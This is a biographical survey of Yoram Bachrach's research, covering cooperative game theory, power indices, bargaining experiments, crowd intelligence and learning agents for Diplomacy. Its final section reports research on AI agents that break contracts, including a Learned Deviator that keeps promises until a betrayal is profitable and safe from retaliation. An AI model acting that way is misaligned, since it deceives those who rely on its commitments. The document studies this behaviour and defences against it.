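# Yoram Bachrach's research career, from cooperative game theory to AI research agents

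## Doctoral work in Jerusalem on power and stability in coalitions

Yoram Bachrach is a computer scientist who works on game theory and artificial intelligence. He completed a doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2008. By July 2009 he had moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, where he stayed until at least 2016. He then worked at the start-up DigitalGenius, and by 2019 he was publishing with colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Since 2025 many of his papers have been about language-model systems that run machine-learning experiments. He now works at FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), a research organisation within Meta.

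### A voting game with three players

Bachrach's doctoral work belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. Its basic model is the coalitional game, which gives every possible group of players, called a coalition, a value that its members can earn together. In one such game, the weighted voting game, each player has a weight. A coalition wins and earns 1 if its members' total weight reaches a set quota, and otherwise it earns 0.

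Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament where a majority needs 51. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, because the large parties have 98 seats together and either one reaches 51 with the small party. The party with 2 seats is therefore as valuable a partner as a party with 49.

A power index measures this influence by how often a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. The Banzhaf index is the share of the coalitions containing a player in which that player is critical, meaning that the coalition wins with the player and loses without. The small party belongs to four coalitions: itself alone, a pair with each large party, and all three together. It is critical in the two pairs, so its index is 1/2, and the same count gives 1/2 for each large party. The Shapley-Shubik index supposes that the players join one at a time, and is the share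 of all possible orders in which a player's arrival produces the win. In this example the second party to join always produces the win, and each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3. If the quota rises to 52, the small party's power falls to zero on both measures, although it still has its 2 seats.

The Shapley-Shubik index is a special case of the Shapley value, a rule that pays each player its average contribution over all orders in which the players could join. Economists regard the Shapley value as a standard of fair division, and Bachrach's DeepMind colleagues later compared the earnings of learning agents with it. A fair division can still be unstable. If the three parties govern together and split the 1 equally, any two of them receive 2/3 in total but could earn 1 by leaving out the third.

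No other division avoids this. Each pair must receive at least 1 to stay, and each party belongs to two of the three pairs, so twice the total payout must be at least 3. The payout must therefore be at least 1.5, but the parties have only 1. The core, the set of ways to share the total so that no group could earn more by leaving, is therefore empty. An outside sponsor could hold the parties together by adding 0.5 on condition that all three stay, which is enough to pay each party 1/2. That 0.5 is the game's cost of stability, the smallest outside subsidy that makes it unprofitable for any group to leave.

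### Rosenschein's multiagent group

Bachrach took up these subjects under Jeffrey Rosenschein, director of the Multiagent Systems Research Group at the Hebrew University. A multiagent system consists of several autonomous programs, which may act for owners with conflicting interests. In a 2013 talk, *Multiagent Systems, and the Search for Appropriate Foundations*, Rosenschein described his research as an attempt to ground such systems in economic theory, voting theory and game theory. In his history of the group's early work, he said that his 1985 paper with Michael Genesereth was the first in AI to use game theory to analyse interactions among agents. Earlier research on distributed AI had assumed that all the programs shared an interest. Without that assumption, a designer has to ask whether each program's owner will find cooperation worthwhile. Rosenschein was publishing on coalitions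 among such programs by 1993.

The university's entry for the thesis, Bachrach (2009), *Computational Aspects of Power and Stability in Cooperative Domains*, lists Rosenschein as supervisor and 2009 as the year of graduation. DBLP's *Yoram Bachrach*, his page in an online bibliography of computer science, dates the thesis to 2008. In his papers of those years, Bachrach studied both subjects in the title, namely how much influence each member of a group has on the outcome (power) and whether the members can share their gains so that nobody wants to leave (stability). Game theorists had defined the relevant measures decades earlier. Bachrach asked whether a computer could calculate them in a reasonable time, which matters if a program has to decide whom to join.

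Several of his fellow students co-wrote papers with him, according to the group's publication list at the Hebrew University. Ariel Procaccia and Ezra Resnick worked with him on power indices, and Reshef Meir and Michael Zuckerman on the cost of stability. Aviv Zohar worked with him much later, in 2015, on a study of Bitcoin mining pools as coalitional games.

Bachrach's first project with Rosenschein, which appears in a list of Hebrew University projects from about 2006, was a payment mechanism for agents who share a network. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what agents report into a decision and a bill for each agent. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism makes honest reporting the best strategy for every agent, but it can collect more money than it pays out. Bachrach and Rosenschein gave up the guarantee of honesty so that the designer could make this surplus as small as desired.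 Under their rules a profitable lie may exist, but finding one is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, however, so a profitable lie may still be easy to find in others. At about the same time, Procaccia, who was in the same group, was showing that a coalition can often manipulate an election easily even where the problem is NP-hard in the worst case.

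### Estimating power from random coalitions

The obstacle in the work on power indices was that they are hard to compute. In a game with n players, each player belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, and the players can arrive in n! orders. With 30 players, that means about 537 million coalitions and more than 10³² orders. *Approximating Power Indices* (Bachrach, Markakis et al., 2008) cites earlier proofs that a general shortcut is unlikely. For example, computing the Shapley-Shubik index of a weighted voting game is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions and at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

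They therefore estimated the index from a random sample, much as a pollster estimates support for a candidate. To find one player's Banzhaf index, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the player in the coalition and toss a fair coin for each of the other players to decide who else joins.
2. Check whether the coalition wins, and whether it would still win without the player. If the player's removal turns a win into a loss, count a hit.
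3. Repeat this k times and divide the number of hits by k.

The chance of a hit in any one trial is exactly the player's Banzhaf index, so the hit rate is an unbiased estimate of it. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about sums of bounded random quantities, then limits the risk of a bad estimate. The probability that the hit rate misses the true index by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²). Requiring this probability to be no larger than δ, and solving for k, gives the sample size:

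k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.69, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives roughly 18,400 trials. The formula does not include the number of players, so a game with ten players and a game with ten thousand need the same number of trials, though each trial takes longer in the larger game. Halving the error quadruples the number of trials, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles it.

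These 18,400 trials estimate the index of a single player. For all n players' estimates to be right at once with probability 1 − δ, each estimate can have at most a δ/n chance of error, so the total number of trials grows in proportion to n ln(n/δ)/ε². For 100 players at the same accuracy, this means about 41,500 trials each, or about 4.1 million in total, far fewer than the 2⁹⁹ coalitions that an exact count would have to examine for even one player.

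Estimating the Shapley-Shubik index changes only the first step. The algorithm puts the players in a random order and checks whether adding the player to those who come earlier turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each trial still has only two possible outcomes, so the same formula applies. For the Shapley value in games where coalitions can earn any amount, the required sample size also depends on how widely a player's contributions vary.

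The guarantee bounds absolute error, which limits its use in very large bodies. Shapley-Shubik indices add up to 1 whenever the full group wins, so with 1,000 players the average index is 0.001, and a margin of 0.01 is ten times that average. Tightening the margin to ε = 0.0001 would require more than 180 million trials for each player under the formula.

Earlier researchers had already applied random sampling to the Shapley value. Bachrach and colleagues added an explicit error guarantee for both indices, valid in any game where each coalition either wins or loses. They also proved that no method could do much better in general if it can learn about a game only by checking whether particular coalitions win. Suppose a player is critical in exactly half of the coalitions that contain half of the other players, and in no others. The player's index is then of the order of 1/√n. A deterministic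 algorithm could check about half of those middle-sized coalitions and find that the player makes no difference in any of them. Until it checks more, it cannot distinguish this game from one in which the player has no power, and the number of such coalitions grows exponentially with n. Random sampling avoids this problem, but Bachrach and colleagues also proved that no randomised algorithm can reach an error smaller than every 1/polynomial in polynomial time. Both limits hold even if P = NP, because they concern the number of coalitions checked rather than the number of computing steps. They do not apply where an algorithm can exploit the structure of a game, such as a known list of weights.

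Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) added experiments to the journal version of *Approximating power indices*, which reached print in 2010. They generated weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, computed the exact indices and ran the sampling algorithm 10,000 times on each game. In a 12-player game with a permitted error of 0.05 and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the average error for the Banzhaf index was 0.008, and only about 9 estimates in 100,000 missed by more than 0.05. About a quarter of the prescribed trials was often enough, which is unsurprising because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst possible case. The games were small because the comparison required exact answers, and computing the exact Shapley-Shubik indices of a 13-player game took about an hour on an ordinary computer of the time.

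### The price of keeping a group together

A power index describes each player's influence but doesn't show whether a coalition will stay together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) starts from a known result about games in which coalitions win or lose. If every winning coalition needs a particular player (a veto player), the stable divisions, known as the core, are exactly those that share the whole gain among the veto players. Without a veto player, the core is empty. In the parliament with a quota of 52, both large parties have a veto, so any split between the two of them is stable and the small party gets nothing. With a quota of 51, no party has a veto and no division is stable.

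Game theorists had usually responded to an empty core by weakening the definition of stability. The least core, for instance, contains the divisions that minimise the most any coalition could gain by leaving. Bachrach and colleagues kept the strict definition and instead let an outside party add a payment Δ to the value of the full group, payable only if everyone stays. The values of all other coalitions stayed the same. The cost of stability is the smallest Δ for which the new game has a non-empty core. It can be found with a linear programme that minimises Δ while giving every coalition at least what it could earn alone. The difficulty is that the programme has a separate condition for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

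For n players of equal weight, any s of whom can win, they found that the subsidy is exactly n/s − 1. The parliament behaves like such a game with n = 3 and s = 2, which again gives 0.5. The subsidy can be much higher. If every player can win alone, each must receive 1, and the subsidy is n − 1. Such a group has little reason to stay together, so the more telling results concern superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. In these games the subsidy is at most √n − 1 times what the full group earns, and for large n some games come close to this limit.

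Their example of such a game uses a finite projective plane, a pattern of points and lines in which any two lines meet. In the smallest one, the players are the seven points, and a coalition wins if it contains all three players on one of the seven lines. The players on each line must together receive at least 1, and each player lies on three lines, so the total payout must be at least 7/3. Paying everyone 1/3 achieves this. The subsidy is then 4/3, more than the 1 that the group earns, so a sponsor would pay it only if the group's cooperation were worth more to the sponsor than to the members. By contrast, in superadditive games where only the size of a coalition matters, the total payout never has to exceed twice the group's earnings.

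Computing the cost exactly is hard even for weighted voting games. Deciding whether a proposed subsidy is large enough is coNP-complete, so a fast general algorithm is very unlikely. The proof uses games with whole-number weights that total 2K and a quota of K. If the players can split into two camps of weight K, each camp can win alone and must receive at least 1, so the total payout must be at least 2. If no such split exists, every winning coalition weighs at least K + 1. Paying each player its weight divided by K + 1 then gives every winning coalition at least 1, and the total stays below 2. A fast algorithm for checking subsidies could therefore also determine whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem.

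The obstacle is milder in practice, because an efficient algorithm finds the exact cost when the weights are small whole numbers. For large weights, Bachrach and colleagues gave a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the true cost, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision. They also analysed a simple rule that pays each player its weight divided by the quota, up to a maximum of 1. The resulting payments are always stable and never total more than twice what is necessary. In the parliament, the rule would pay 49/51 to each large party and 2/51 to the small one, about 1.96 in all, where 1.5 is enough. The total is too high because the rule pays the large parties for seats that give them no extra power.

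### Networks and skills

Many of the Jerusalem papers applied these ideas to games with more structure than a vote. In a network flow game, each player controls one link, and a coalition wins if its links can carry a required amount from a source to a destination. Bachrach and Rosenschein proved that computing the Banzhaf index is #P-complete in these games too, but found a fast algorithm for a restricted class in which the coalition only has to connect the two points. *Power and stability in connectivity games* (Bachrach, Rosenschein and Porat, 2008) gives each player a node instead of a link, and a coalition wins if it connects a chosen set of important nodes. A node with a high power index is a likely point of failure, so a network operator would want to protect it first.

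Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008) modelled teamwork in *Coalitional Skill Games*. Each player has certain skills, each task requires certain skills, and a coalition's value depends on the tasks its members can cover together. Bachrach returned to this model in a 2013 journal paper with Rosenschein and David Parkes. In 2009, when he was already at Microsoft, he combined the work on networks and subsidies in a study with Resnick, Meir and Rosenschein of the cost of stability in network flow games.

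## Research at Microsoft in Cambridge and at DigitalGenius

Bachrach had joined Microsoft Research in Cambridge by July 2009 and was still a researcher there in 2016, when he, Nowozin and colleagues presented their work at a company event on machine learning (*Session two*, 2016). His papers from these years list the laboratory as his affiliation but don't name a group. By 2017 he was giving his affiliation as DigitalGenius, a British start-up. His job title there and the exact dates he joined and left are not known.

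Bachrach wrote papers with one Microsoft colleague, Thore Graepel, over a decade. In 2013 Graepel led the laboratory's Online Services and Advertising and Applied Games group, according to Microsoft Research's *Machine Learning Summit 2013* (2013). Their first joint paper in DBLP, from 2011, concerns a bargaining game called Rip-off and was co-written with Pushmeet Kohli of the laboratory's Machine Learning and Perception group. Bachrach and Graepel wrote together on crowdsourcing and personality until 2014, and again from 2019 to 2021, when Bachrach was at DeepMind, on how learning agents negotiate, communicate and form teams. Bachrach also published a 2014 paper on pricing in cloud computing with Peter Key, who led a team on networks, economics and algorithms. Michal Kosinski, of the University of Cambridge, worked with him on Crowd IQ, a study of how well a group's pooled answers score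 on an intelligence test.

Bachrach continued to publish theory at Microsoft, but he also began to use data from people. Some of it came from experiments on the voting games he had analysed in Jerusalem.

### How people bargain in voting games

The Shapley value is a standard of fairness, and people who bargain for money may ignore it. In *Rip-off*, Bachrach, Kohli and Graepel (2011) tested whether it still predicts what they win. In their online game, each of five players has a weight below 1, and a team needs a total weight of at least 1 to win £1. Each player picks a team and names the share of the pound they want. All weights and choices are visible, and players can change their choices at any time, but nobody may join a team that already has enough weight. The game ends as soon as the members of a team with enough weight ask for £1 or less in total. They receive what they asked for,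 and everyone else gets nothing.

On one board, two players have a weight of 0.4 and three have 0.25. A team can win with both large players and any small one, or with one large player and all three small ones. The Shapley value is 30p for each large player and about 13p for each small one, so a large player has 1.6 times the weight of a small player but 2.25 times the power. No player has a veto, so the core is empty. But Rip-off ends at the first agreement, so the excluded players have no time to tempt anyone away with a better offer.

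Twenty volunteers played in four groups of five, for 90 minutes per group, and kept their winnings. For each group and each board, Bachrach and colleagues added up what players had won with each weight over all the games, then compared that weight's share of the total with its Shapley value. The correlation was 95%. Individual agreements varied more, so the result applies to averages. The sample was also small, and because the comparison included no other predictor, a player's weight alone might have predicted the winnings nearly as well.

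Bachrach took up the subject again at DigitalGenius, with colleagues in Israel and Singapore. In *How to Form Winning Coalitions in Mixed Human-Computer Settings* (2017), Mash, Gal and colleagues tried to predict individual decisions and build a program that could profit from the predictions. They recruited 111 software engineering students who had not studied game theory. Each game had five players with weights between 1 and 9, and a coalition with a total weight of 10 won 100 points, worth a cent each. The software chose one player at random to propose a coalition and a division of the points. If every member accepted, the game ended and the next one began with different players. If anyone refused, a new proposer had a turn. Games were limited to three rounds, but the players did not know this. The students played 180 games and made 343 proposals.

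To predict who would accept, Mash and colleagues adapted the Deegan-Packel power index, which counts only winning coalitions that need every member to win. Their version assumes that the coalition always includes the proposer and that members share the points in proportion to their weights. For example, if the weights are 8, 2 and 3 and the player with weight 2 proposes, the only suitable partner is the player with weight 8. The index then gives that partner 80 points, the proposer 20 and the player with weight 3 nothing.

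They fed the index into a statistical model, together with the shares that the proposer and the responder would get. They measured the model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.71 with the new index, 0.68 with the Shapley value and 0.65 with the Banzhaf index. These differences are small. Every version of the model also used the shares on offer, and the only comparison without an index was a rule that always predicted acceptance, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the measures of power and how much from people's preference for larger offers.

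The program used these predictions to choose its proposals. For each possible division, in steps of five points, it multiplied its own share by the probability that all the other members would accept, and it picked the division with the highest product. For example, if the program keeps 50 points and two partners would each accept with probability 0.9, its expected gain is 50 × 0.81, or 40.5 points. If keeping 60 points cut each probability to 0.75, the expected gain would fall to about 34.

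Mash and colleagues then recruited 32 more people and ran 120 games, some with five people and some with four people and the program:

| | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average points as proposer | 43.8 | 27.3 |
| Proposed coalitions that formed | 79% | 70% |
| Individual offers accepted | 86% | 85% |
| Average points as responder | 34.7 | 27.9 |

Most of the program's advantage as a proposer came from asking for more. If people had kept their usual shares but succeeded 79% of the time, they would have gained only about 3.5 points. As a responder, the program accepted any offer of at least five points, while 35% of people refused offers of 20 or less.

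People also made proposals that ignored the other players' power. In one game with weights 6, 2, 2, 2 and 1, no coalition could reach 10 without the player with weight 6, but the player with weight 1 offered that player only 15 points, offered the others 15, 20 and 20, and kept 30. About 41% of human offers gave a stronger responder no more than a weaker one, and most of these failed. Of the coalitions people formed, 23% had more members than they needed, which left less for each member and gave more people the chance to refuse.

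The program made only 32 proposals, and it never faced the same group again after reaching a deal. A player who expects to meet the others again might lose by taking so much, so Mash and colleagues planned to study repeated games. A longer version of the study, *Human-computer Coalition Formation in Weighted Voting Games* (Mash, Fairstein and colleagues, 2020), found that programs based on the Shapley value also outperformed people. It also cites three-player laboratory games in which equal division described more than 80% of the outcomes, evidence that people do not always bargain according to their power.

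### Pooling answers and grading without a key

Bachrach also used the Shapley value to measure what each person adds to a group's knowledge. In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) took the answers of 138 British teenagers to Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test of 60 puzzles with eight possible answers each. They drew random groups from this sample, chose each group's most common answer to every puzzle, and scored the result as if one person had taken the test. The study appeared again as an online preprint in 2024.

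The average individual IQ was just under 100. A group of 14 scored about 115, and larger groups did little better. Voting helps because wrong answers tend to scatter. If 40% of people choose the right answer and the other 60% spread evenly over the seven wrong ones, each wrong answer gets less than 9% of the votes, and a large group will almost always be right. If many people make the same mistake, voting can make the result worse. Bachrach and colleagues suggested that this is why very large groups of people with IQs between 80 and 90 did worse than somewhat smaller ones.

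A group was more likely to beat its own best member if its members had similar IQs. Groups whose members all had IQs between 95 and 105, for example, scored well above their best member. In groups drawn from the whole sample, the best member usually did better than the group's vote, and larger groups were more likely to include someone exceptional, though an organiser may not know who that person is.

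To measure individual contributions, Bachrach and colleagues treated the test as a coalitional game in which a coalition's value is its pooled IQ score. They estimated each person's Shapley value with the random-sampling method from his doctoral years. People with higher IQs generally contributed more, but the contributions of people with an IQ of 105 ranged from large to negative. Someone who can solve puzzles that the rest of the group gets wrong contributes more than an equally able person who can solve only the puzzles the others can.

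A simple vote counts everyone equally. The Crowd IQ study also tried a method that gave more weight to able participants, but it did not consistently do better. Bachrach, Minka and colleagues (2012), in *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers*, developed a fuller model that estimates the correct answers, the participants' abilities and the questions' difficulties all at once. It assumes that a person with ability a knows the answer to a question of difficulty d with probability

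Φ(√τ (a − d))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and τ measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker participants. Participants who know the answer give it, and the rest guess at random. If a participant's ability equals the question's difficulty, the chance of knowing the answer is 1/2. With eight options, guessing adds 1/16, so the chance of a correct response is about 56%.

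The model starts with every answer equally likely and with broad assumptions about ability and difficulty. When people often agree with the likely answers, the model raises its estimate of their ability and gives their responses more weight, which changes the likely answers. An algorithm called expectation propagation repeats these adjustments until the estimates settle.

Under the model, a minority's answer can beat the majority's. Suppose two people who each know the answer with probability 0.8 choose C, and three who each know it with probability 0.2 choose F. If C is correct, each able person had a 0.825 chance of choosing C and each weaker person had a 0.1 chance of choosing F. The probability of all five responses is then 0.825² × 0.1³, or about 0.00068. If F is correct, the same calculation gives 0.025² × 0.3³, or about 0.000017. C is therefore about 40 times as likely as F, although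 F has more votes.

With the responses of 120 people and no answer key, the model identified the correct answer to 46 of the 60 puzzles, while the best participant solved 50. When Bachrach and colleagues graded everyone against the inferred answers, the scores accounted for about 72% of the variation in the true scores. Estimating ability improved the results more than estimating difficulty, and giving the model some correct answers in advance improved them further. If all the answers are known, the model can shorten a test by choosing each person's next question to reduce uncertainty about that person's ability. At every test length, this method produced smaller errors than a fixed set of questions.

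The benefit was much smaller on real crowdsourced work. In a set of 369 judgements about whether a search result was relevant, the model got 210 right and a majority vote 206. Random guessing between the two possible answers would get about 185 right. The model also assumes that everyone tries to answer correctly, which paid workers may not do.

### Personality from Facebook profiles

The same interest in inferring hidden traits from visible behaviour led Bachrach to social networks. In *Personality and Patterns of Facebook Usage* (2012), Bachrach, Kosinski and colleagues used data on 180,000 people who had taken a personality questionnaire through a Facebook application called myPersonality. The questionnaire measured openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). They compared the scores with simple counts, such as the number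 of friends, groups, "likes" and photos a user had. Earlier studies had used at most a few hundred people, mostly students, and had contradicted one another.

The large sample made even weak relationships statistically significant. The strongest correlation, between extraversion and the number of friends, was only 0.18. For 5,000 users with complete data, Bachrach and colleagues combined all the counts to predict each trait. They reported that the predictions explained 33% of the variation (R²) in extraversion, 26% in neuroticism, 17% in conscientiousness, 11% in openness and 1% in agreeableness.

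These figures may be too high. The predictions were percentiles, and placing every user at the 50th percentile would give a typical error of about 29 points. An R² of 0.33 should reduce this to about 24, but the reported error for extraversion is 27, which implies an R² of about 0.13. The errors for all five traits fit the published figures better if those figures are correlations, not squared correlations. Either way, predictions with an error of 27 points are too inaccurate to judge one person reliably, though they might still be useful to an advertiser sorting millions of users.

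Bachrach and colleagues suggested that companies could divide people into segments by personality and tailor advertisements to each. They did not discuss the privacy risks. They reported that users had consented to the research use of their data and could control what the application stored, but they treated this control mainly as a source of bias in the sample. *Manifestations of user personality in website choice and behaviour* (Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) covered a larger sample of more than a third of a million users and also examined the websites they chose. Bachrach's 2016 talk at Microsoft was about how people make hiring decisions from social network profiles.

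### Customer-service language at DigitalGenius

DigitalGenius began by building chatbots for large companies. By 2018 it was training neural networks on past customer-service conversations to automate some replies and help human staff with others, and its clients included the airline KLM, according to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* (2018). Bachrach's publications from 2017 and 2018 closely match this business. DBLP lists four papers on neural networks for language that he wrote with Sam Coope, Andrej Zukov Gregoric and others. One is about choosing the best answer to a question from a set of candidates, and another is about attaching several labels to a text, which a company could use to sort incoming messages. The other two are about named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. In 2017 he also published a paper with Ryota Tomioka,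 who had spoken at the same Microsoft event in 2016, on improving conversation models. Their method was a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a reward.

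## Negotiating agents and cooperative AI at DeepMind

Bachrach began publishing with DeepMind colleagues in 2019, and he gave DeepMind in London as his affiliation in 2020 and December 2022. His role is clearest in Anthony, Eccles and colleagues' *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), where the statement of contributions lists him among the people who designed and programmed the learning algorithm, evaluation methods and neural network improvements. He also wrote the paper with Thomas Anthony and Marc Lanctot. Thore Graepel, Bachrach's former Microsoft colleague, advised the project.

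### Learning to form a team

At Microsoft and DigitalGenius, Bachrach had used voting-game experiments to study how people bargain. At DeepMind he asked whether programs could learn to bargain without human data or rules written for the particular game. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained groups of five agents on weighted voting games. The agents' weights were usually close to 6, and a team needed a total weight of 15 to win a fixed reward.

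The agents played these games under two sets of bargaining rules. One, Propose-Accept, resembles the 2017 DigitalGenius experiment in that a randomly chosen agent proposes each deal and every member must consent. But after each refusal, the game has a fixed probability of ending, in which case no one gets anything.

Team Patches puts the same game on a 15 by 15 grid with a few coloured patches. Agents form a team by moving to the same patch, and they name the shares they want, as in Rip-off. With a reward of 7 units, for example, agents with weights 7 and 8 win if they stand on the same patch and demand 3 and 4. If they demand 4 each, they have to keep negotiating. If there is no agreement after 100 steps, everyone gets nothing.

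Each agent learned separately, from its own observations and rewards. In Propose-Accept, each agent's neural network estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring, and the training algorithm corrected these estimates as the agent played. The agents trained for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights, and Bachrach and colleagues then tested them on 50 new sets.

For comparison, Bachrach and colleagues wrote two simple bots for Propose-Accept. One proposed shares in proportion to the members' weights, and the other in proportion to their Shapley values. They then compared what a learning agent earned among four other learners with what a bot earned in the same position. The learner averaged 20.3% of the reward, the weight-based bot 17.8% and the Shapley-based bot 18.5%. (Five agents who share one reward cannot average more than 20%, so the learners' figure must be slightly too high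 or cover an uneven mix of positions.)

These bots were weak opponents. Each rejected half of the offers that exactly matched the share it calculated as fair, losing deals that a better-tuned bot would have made. The four learners had also trained alongside the bot and could adapt to its behaviour. In one test, they trained with the weight-based bot and then played the Shapley-based one, whose share rose only from 18.5% to 18.8%. Bachrach and colleagues concluded only that the agents bargained sensibly, and acknowledged that a bot carefully built for one protocol could beat them. The advantage of learning is that nobody has to write a new bot when the rules change.

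Under both sets of rules, the agents' average winnings were close to the Shapley value in most games. When some players had much more power than others, the strong players won more than the weak ones, but by less than the Shapley value predicts. The fit improved when the researchers allowed games in which all five players had equal power. That is weak evidence, however, because each player's Shapley value in those games is a fifth, and agents that ignored power would also average about a fifth.

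Bachrach and colleagues tested whether the agents deviated because they could not work out their own power. This seems unlikely, because a network smaller than the agents' own learned to predict Shapley values accurately from examples, and agents that received everyone's Shapley value as an input still deviated in the same way. The more likely causes are the bargaining rules and the difficulty of learning while all the other agents are changing too.

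Self-interested agents may also have no reason to reach the Shapley value exactly. Bachrach and colleagues worked out the rational strategies for a version of Propose-Accept with a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, any positive offer is better than nothing, so the proposer can give each partner a single unit and keep the rest. Reasoning backwards from there gives the lowest acceptable offer in each earlier round. The resulting payoffs correlate with the Shapley value but differ from it.

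Location also mattered, although the Shapley value does not account for it. In Team Patches, the agent with the highest weight earned much less when it started far from the patches, because the others had time to agree without it.

### Diplomacy without communication

Diplomacy is a harder test of cooperation because alliances shift throughout the game. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding a majority of them. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless it has support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Players write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

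Each turn has between about 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders. In 2019, researchers at Mila, an institute in Montreal, trained a network called DipNet to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games. It easily beat the older rule-based programs, but their attempt to improve it with reinforcement learning failed.

Anthony and colleagues also started from a network that imitated people. They improved it by policy iteration, which repeatedly looks for moves that beat the current policy (the rule for choosing moves) and trains the network to play them. Finding the best reply exactly would take far too long, so they estimated it from random samples, as Bachrach had done with power indices:

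1. Draw several sets of orders that the other six players might give.
2. Draw a number of candidate orders for the player.
3. Combine each candidate with each set of opposing orders, work out the next position, and use a second network to estimate the player's chance of winning from there.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average estimate.

For a candidate c and B sets of opposing orders b₁ to b_B, the average is

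Q(c) = (1/B) × [v(T(s, c, b₁)) + … + v(T(s, c, b_B))]

Here s is the current position, T gives the next position and v is the estimated chance of winning. The agents play many games this way. One network is then trained on the results to predict the chosen orders and the other to predict who wins, and the next round begins with the improved networks.

Always replying to the latest policy can make strategies cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses the move that beats the opponent's last one never settles on a sound strategy. To avoid this, FPPI-2, the method Anthony and colleagues judged strongest, drew the opponents' orders from all earlier versions of the network. It approximates fictitious play, a classical procedure in which each player replies to the whole history of the others' strategies.

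Seven equally good players would each score about 14%. One FPPI-2 agent scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six FPPI-2 agents. Another variant scored 26.4% against DipNet, but FPPI-2 did best against the other agents trained by policy iteration.

The agents still had weaknesses, and the best program for exploiting them won 48% of its games. Griffin (2021), in *Google DeepMind is teaching AI to play Diplomacy*, reports that DeepMind and a rival team at Facebook both found their systems hard to exploit, but DeepMind's own paper calls its agents "fairly exploitable". Facebook's program, SearchBot, played people on a Diplomacy website and ranked in the top 2%. Anthony and colleagues left human-level play as an open question.

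### Contracts, broken promises and sanctions

In the full game, players talk before each turn and may lie. The 2020 paper had warned that research on this version could produce manipulative agents, and proposed using the game to study such behaviour safely. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, of Diplomacy, took up that proposal. They kept the no-press agents' networks fixed and added a way to agree on contracts, each of which limits what two players may do in the next turn. They tried two protocols:

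- Under Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract between two agents is peace. Neither may attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it.
- Under Propose-Choose, each agent can offer every other agent a contract that specifies all the orders both will give. Each agent then chooses one of the contracts that it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect if both sides choose it. Agents therefore compete for partners, and a one-sided offer will probably fail.

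An agent values a contract by simulating the next turn many times and estimating each side's chance of winning with and without it. The negotiation methods use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. For example, if one deal would raise one player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and the other's by 1, and a second deal would raise both by 3, the products are 6 and 9. The solution selects the second deal, although its total gain is smaller.

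In the first experiment, agents had to keep their contracts. Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiating agents with silent ones in groups of seven and ran 10,000 games for each mixture. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators. If the win rates add up to 100%, a ratio of 2.49 with six negotiators and one silent agent means each negotiator wins about 15.6% of the time and the silent agent about 6.3%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so most of the ratio comes from the silent agent's loss.

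Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break their contracts, as the rules of Diplomacy permit. A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts and then chooses its moves as if it had not. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, simulates the next turn and picks its own most profitable move. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the contract-keeping agents they played against. Contracts help allies coordinate by making their moves easier to predict, but a deviator can exploit that predictability.

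Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators make no more deals with an agent that has broken a contract with them. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the offender lose. For the rest of the game, they choose the move with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × the offender's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance and the offender with 25%, while another would leave them with 18% and 10%. The scores are −5 and +8, so the agent gives up two points of its own chance to cost the offender fifteen. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

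Conditional Deviators break a contract whenever they see even a small gain, so they provoke retaliation early. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents:

| Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
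|---|---|---|
| Extra wins relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |

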